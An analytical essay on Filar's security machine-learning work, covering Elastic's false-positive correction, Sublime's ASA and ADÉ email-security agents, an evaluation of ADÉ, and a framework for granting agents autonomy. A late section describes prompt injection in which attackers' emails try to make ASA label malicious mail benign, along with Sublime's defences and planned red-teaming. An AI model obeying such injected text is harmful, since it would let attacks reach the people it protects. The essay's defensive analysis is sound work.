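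The proposed fix uses a second model, which converts a document's macro code into a row of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the document malicious if the total is above zero. When an analyst marks a false positive, the software makes the smallest change to the weights that moves that document's total to −1. If x is the document's row of numbers and s is its original total, the software subtracts (1 + s)x/‖x‖² from the weights, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. For a document that scored 0.5, this lowers the total by 1.5, to −1. The customer doesn't have to send the document to anyone or wait weeks for a new model.

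Without corrections, the second model flagged 34 of the 58 documents (58.62%). When the researchers showed it the documents one at a time and corrected each error, it made 2.5 errors on average (4.33%). In 200 trials with the documents in random order, it never made more than five. The paper's headline figure, a 23-fold reduction, compares that average with the original classifier's 58 errors. Compared with the second model before correction, the reduction is about 14-fold. Since most of the documents came from two programs, correcting the model on one document probably helped with many of the others, so a customer with more varied false positives might see less benefit.

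The second model is a much weaker detector. With both models set to flag about 0.1% of harmless files, it caught only 58.35% of malware, while the original caught 99.65%. Corrections lowered its detection rate to about 28% until the researchers reset the cutoff. Raff and colleagues argued that a weaker detector is better than one the customer switches off in frustration. That is reasonable as a last resort, but the customer would miss more than 400 malicious files in 1,000 instead of fewer than four. They also suggested running both models and giving a lower priority to alerts on which they disagree, which looks like the better option.

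An analyst might also mark real malware as harmless by mistake, so the software uses summaries of the training data to estimate how much each correction would damage the model overall. It can then warn the analyst or reject the change. When the researchers swapped the labels on some files, the estimates closely followed the actual damage.

On his CV, Filar also reports that a service at Elastic learned from feedback on alerts and reduced false positives by about 40% within 48 hours of a new model's release. This figure covers all customers, whereas the paper is about adapting a model to one customer, so the two probably describe different systems. He doesn't give the starting number of false positives or say whether the service caused Elastic to miss more malware.

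## AI agents for email security at Sublime, and how much freedom to give them

The most damaging emails may contain nothing that a malware classifier could catch. In business email compromise, for example, an attacker poses as a chief executive and asks an employee to send money. The message has no attachment or link to scan.

Sublime checks email against rules in its own Message Query Language (MQL), and Filar's first models there gave those rules more information to use. Filar's *Unmasking BEC attacks using Natural Language Understanding + MQL* (2023) describes a model that labels the sender's intent and picks out urgent wording. A rule can then match a message that carries the chief executive's name, reads like a fraud attempt and presses for quick action.

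Other models look for fake login pages. As Filar explains in *Detecting Credential Phishing using Deep Learning + MQL* (2023), the software opens a suspicious link in an automated browser, takes a screenshot and compares any logo with a database of commonly imitated brands. It also measures the distance between input boxes, because username and password fields usually sit close together.

In 2024 Sublime released Attack Score, which uses decision trees to turn hundreds of yes-or-no signals into a verdict and lists the signals that mattered most. Filar argued in *Sublime Attack Score* that security teams should adopt machine learning only if it is interpretable and transparent. That standard became harder to meet when Sublime began using AI agents.

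### ASA and ADÉ

Sublime released its Autonomous Security Analyst (ASA) in April 2025, according to *Sublime's AI agents are just the tip of the platform* by Aryan Luthra, a machine-learning researcher at the company. ASA investigates emails that employees report as suspicious. Since February 2026 it has also handled messages that Sublime's rules flag but Attack Score can't settle.

ASA chooses its own tools for each message. It can follow links, open attachments, look up a sender's history or start smaller agents to investigate one part of the message. It then labels the message malicious, spam, graymail (bulk mail that some recipients want), benign or unknown. Unknown messages always go to a person.

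Sublime Security's product documentation, *ASA*, describes two modes. In passive mode, ASA writes a report but takes no action on the messages. In active mode, it can quarantine messages, move them to the trash or clear them from the analysts' queue, depending on what the customer has allowed for each verdict.

The Autonomous Detection Engineer (ADÉ) starts from one malicious email that Sublime missed and writes an MQL rule to catch others like it. It studies the email, searches for similar rules and drafts a new one. It then checks the syntax, tries the rule on the original email and runs it over past mail. Smaller agents assess the results, and ADÉ revises the rule until the results are acceptable. By default a person must approve the finished rule, much as Artemis asked for confirmation before stopping a program.

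### Testing ADÉ against human experts

Bertiger and colleagues wanted to know whether ADÉ wrote useful rules or what sceptical engineers call "plausible sounding nonsense". Bertiger, Filar and Luthra wrote the paper with Stefano Meschiari, Aiden Mitchell, Sam Scholten and Vivek Sharath, all at Sublime. Bertiger was due to present it at CAMLIS on 23 October 2025.

The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base. They gave ADÉ a malicious email that the missing rule would have caught and asked it to write a replacement. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to Sublime over 14 days, and experts labelled the relevant messages by hand.

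They used three metrics. The first, detection accuracy, is the average of two shares:

score = ½ × (malicious emails caught ÷ all emails flagged + malicious emails no other rule caught ÷ all emails flagged)

The second metric estimates how easily an attacker could get around a rule. A rule gains points (R) for checking behaviour, such as whether the sender is new to the organisation, and penalties (P) for matching exact details that an attacker can easily change, such as a web address. The formula is:

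brittleness = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(k(R/P − x₀)))

The constants k and x₀ set the steepness and midpoint of the curve. Brittleness falls as points increase relative to penalties. Robustness is 1 − brittleness/100.

The third metric is the cost of getting a rule with valid syntax, which is the cost of each attempt multiplied by the number of attempts.

The paper lists 18 test rules but gives results for only 11, without explaining what happened to the other seven. The totals below add up the results for those 11, so an email caught by two rules counts twice.

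| Result | Human rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught | 3,345 | 740 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 66 | 16 |
| Share of flagged emails that were malicious | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Average brittleness | 68.8 | 69.1 |

The human rules caught about four and a half times as many malicious emails as ADÉ's. Bertiger and colleagues called the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges", since ADÉ worked from one email while the human experts wrote their rules for a broad pattern of attacks. A customer who relied on ADÉ alone would still miss emails that the human rules caught.

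In *More than “plausible nonsense”*, a post about the results, Filar and Bertiger (2025) credited ADÉ's rules with "near-perfect precision". Ten of the 11 rules flagged no harmless emails, but the other, for messages imitating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, flagged 16. This left ADÉ no more precise overall than the human experts. The Coinbase rule was also the only ADÉ rule to catch more malicious emails than its human counterpart, 116 against 33.

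ADÉ's rules scored higher on accuracy than the human rules in five comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. But the score doesn't measure how many attacks a rule catches. For fake voicemail notifications, the human rule caught 304 malicious emails and flagged 40 harmless ones, for a score of 0.826. ADÉ's rule caught six malicious emails and flagged no harmless ones, for a score of 0.917. A company would probably prefer the human rule, even with 40 mistakes to sort through.

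The paper gives ADÉ's rules a brittleness of 69, which by its formula means a robustness of only 0.31, yet the authors call the rules "quite robust". Filar and Bertiger use a robustness scale on which anything above 68 is good, so the table's heading is probably wrong. Either way, ADÉ matches the human experts. But ADÉ gets feedback on robustness while it writes, which may help it score well without making its rules harder to evade. The researchers examined only the text of the rules and planned to test them against altered attacks later.

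The cost results are clearer. ADÉ needed one to three attempts to produce valid syntax and cost $1.51 to $5.13 per rule. Those figures exclude the time people spent reviewing the rules.

*CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write detection rules, cites the Sublime paper among studies that test rule-writing in isolation. The Sublime researchers gave ADÉ the malicious email, but a detection engineer also has to work out from reports and data which threats need a rule.

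### "Trust, Then Autonomy"

Even a good test does not settle what an agent should be allowed to do. Filar addressed this question in a talk on 7 May 2026, which he summarises in *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026). He starts by complaining that vendors sell products as autonomous when a person still has to approve every action.

Filar's first premise is that the customer, not the vendor, should decide how much autonomy an agent gets. The customer bears the damage if the agent quarantines an important message or lets an attack through.

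The second is that autonomy should match the evidence. Filar would choose a well-designed system that needs approval over a poorly designed one that acts alone, and he doesn't treat a higher level of autonomy as better in itself. The table combines his five levels with the evidence and human controls in Sublime Security's full guide to the framework.

| Level | What the AI does | Evidence that it works | Human control |
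|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Provides information; people decide and act | Benchmark results | Records of its decisions |
| 2. Guided | Recommends an action and gives reasons | Repeatable tests | Approval before each action |
| 3. Supervised | Acts within set limits | Red-team results | Review after the action |
| 4. Conditional | Acts alone in well-tested situations | Continuous monitoring | Detecting and reversing mistakes |
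| 5. Full autonomy | Acts alone across well-understood situations | Its record at Level 4 | None listed |

In the guide's table, human control disappears at Level 5, although the guide describes trust as the only difference between Levels 4 and 5.

Third, the evidence must come from the customer's own environment. A vendor can choose easy examples for a demonstration, and one company's ordinary email may look strange at another. Filar wants customers to begin at Level 2, test the system on their own mail and require approval for everything. They can then switch to reviewing actions afterwards, and later check less often.

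The last premise is that people must be able to see how the system makes decisions, get a reason for each one and reconstruct every action. Otherwise, a customer can't tell whether a good record came from sound judgement or from easy cases.

Filar sorts vendors into three stages by the evidence they offer. At "crawl", they rely on demonstrations. At "walk", they have defined benchmarks and methods that others can repeat. At "run", they show improvement over months and compare the system with human analysts. He cites the ADÉ paper as an example of the rigour needed to move from "walk" to "run". The paper includes a human comparison, but it gives results from only one point in time.

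He also suggests six questions for buyers to ask. They include what the AI gets wrong and how the customer would find out, whether outsiders have red-teamed it, and whether the customer can see the test method as well as the results. He also wants buyers to ask how much damage a wrong decision at 3 a.m. could do and how to reverse it. His 2018 advice to buyers mostly covered training data and retraining, because a malware classifier could do little beyond blocking a file.

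Filar calls his position "AI optimism with discipline" and describes its logic as "domain-general". The argument for gradual permission carries over to other fields if mistakes show up soon enough to be counted and are small enough to recover from. A customer can restore a wrongly quarantined email, for example, but an operator couldn't safely collect a record of failures where a single error could be disastrous.

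Others have proposed similar schemes, including the security vendor SIRP, whose *Autonomous SOC Manifesto* has six levels modelled on the standard for self-driving cars. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* has a security team fill in a row for each workflow instead of rating a whole product on one scale. The team records how much authority the AI has in that workflow and extends that authority as it comes to trust the AI. ASA's settings are closer to this approach than to a five-level scale, since a customer can let ASA quarantine malicious messages automatically while people still handle spam.

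### Calibration and missed attacks

A customer deciding whether to let an agent act alone needs to know its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *AI safety evolved*, a June 2026 post by Filar and Luthra, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent labels 1,000 messages malicious with high confidence and people check the labels. One month 97% are correct, but after a change to the model only 91% are.

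Accuracy falls by six points, which triples errors from 30 to 90. If the customer automatically quarantines these messages, 60 more harmless emails disappear from people's inboxes. In the example, Sublime doesn't release the new model because of this drop, but the post also lists a commitment to block releases for this reason among the company's future plans.

Sublime also uses the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones:

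Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the email is malicious and 0 if it is harmless. If a model gives a harmless email a 95% chance of being malicious, its score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. A 60% estimate would still favor the wrong answer, but its score would be (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. The model's overall score is the average over many emails, and lower is better.

Filar and Luthra explain these measures but publish no results for ASA. Their example covers only emails that the agent labeled malicious. Someone has to find the attacks it labeled benign before anyone can count them. In its guide, Sublime tells buyers to ask for the false-negative rate, the share of attacks that a system misses, though Filar and his co-authors had written in 2025 that false negatives are "incredibly hard to track".

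Filar co-wrote *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026), which returns to the shortage of labels. A harness is the software around a model that runs it as an agent. The paper proposes checking whether a "student" harness comes to match the predictions of a "teacher", and this check doesn't require people to label the data. It can show that the student is learning, but a student that copies the teacher's mistakes will also look successful.

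### Attackers who target the agent

Prompt injection means putting text in an AI system's input to make the system treat it as an instruction. ASA is an obvious target because attackers write many of the emails it reads. In *How Sublime's AI agents are secure by design* (2026), Filar acknowledges that no defence is perfect.

Sublime separates email content from the agent's instructions and marks the subject, body, links and attachments as untrusted. When its engineers change a model or its instructions, they test the new version on a collection of real prompt injections. Filar emphasizes permissions most, though, and writes in *Secure-by-Design Agents* (2026) that "defense should not depend on the model behaving". Sublime's platform checks an agent's requests as it would a human analyst's, so a manipulated agent still can't contact outside services or change the system's configuration.

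This is a good defence against an attacker who wants to take over the agent for another purpose. It does less against the attack that Filar and Luthra say Sublime sees most often, which tries to get a malicious email labelled benign, because ASA already has permission to give that verdict. If the customer lets ASA clear benign messages from the analysts' queue, the attacker can succeed without breaking any access rules. The customer can have a person check those messages, but then loses much of the time that ASA was meant to save.

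Past accuracy may also be a poor guide when attackers adapt. Filar accepts that an attacker can study how an agent reasons and look for what it ignores. His answer is to test continuously. Sublime monitors its models daily, looks for attacks that got through, and has its own staff and outside testers attack the agents. As of June 2026, it also planned to build an agent that writes malicious emails ASA will mark as safe, much like the one Filar and his Endgame colleagues used against a malware classifier. Another planned addition was a "circuit breaker" to pause an agent whose pattern of decisions suddenly changes.

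These measures make Level 4 easier to defend than Level 5. If attackers find a new weakness, ASA's earlier record is little guide to how it will handle the next attack, and someone has to notice the change. Customers can reduce ASA's autonomy at any time, but Filar's framework, which gives steps for increasing it, has no comparable test for when to reduce it.

### Explanations and independent evidence

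Sublime only partly meets Filar's own demand that decisions be explained. Filar and Luthra admit that the company doesn't rank the signals behind a verdict, so it can't say which one made a message malicious. Yet they end the same post with "You can see exactly why Sublime came to that verdict". According to Sublime Security's *Attack Score*, the older model does show the two to five signals that contributed most.

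Filar and Luthra say that ranking has been a lower priority because Sublime designed its detection engine to collect as many signals as possible. ASA's reports cite the links, files and sender history it examined, so an analyst can check the facts, but they don't show which item decided the verdict. Sublime tests this more directly by changing parts of an email to see whether the verdict changes, though the post doesn't say that customers see the results. Customers get ASA's full report only for messages that employees report. For messages that Sublime's rules flag, they get only a summary.

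Researchers elsewhere also stress the reasoning behind an answer. For Elastic, the most dangerous failure is a confident, fluent answer that isn't based on a real search. Saxe (2026), in *The Hard Part Isn't Building the Agent*, argues that security labels are too unreliable for accuracy figures to be enough, so evaluators should judge an agent's reasoning as they would a human engineer's. If he is right, the missing ranking is a more serious gap than Filar and Luthra suggest.

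The public figures for ASA and ADÉ come from Sublime and its customers. Sublime Security's *Autonomous Security Analyst* page advertises that ASA handles 99.7% of triage volume without analyst review, but this figure measures workload and doesn't show how many verdicts were right. Sublime Security's *How ASA thinks* quotes an early customer who reviewed more than 100 messages and found ASA more accurate than the company's analysts. The post also promised that Sublime would run a study of accuracy and response times over several months.

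Filar discussed the framework in Sublime Security's June webinar *Trust, then autonomy* (2026). The other speaker was Megan Baker, head of information security at Georgian. She was not an independent judge either, because Georgian had led Sublime's funding round in October 2025, according to Sacra's *Sublime Security*.

Filar's best answer to this problem is the third premise of his framework. Customers who run ASA in passive mode can compare its verdicts on their own mail with those of their analysts, without relying on Sublime's figures. Filar's *Introducing a new framework for evaluating autonomy in security AI* calls this process intentionally slow, but the documentation recommends only "a week or two" of it before switching to active mode, which is short. Suppose employees at a small company report 20 malicious emails in that time. An agent that misses one attack in ten would still have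 about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The company would need a much longer trial to tell that agent from a better one.
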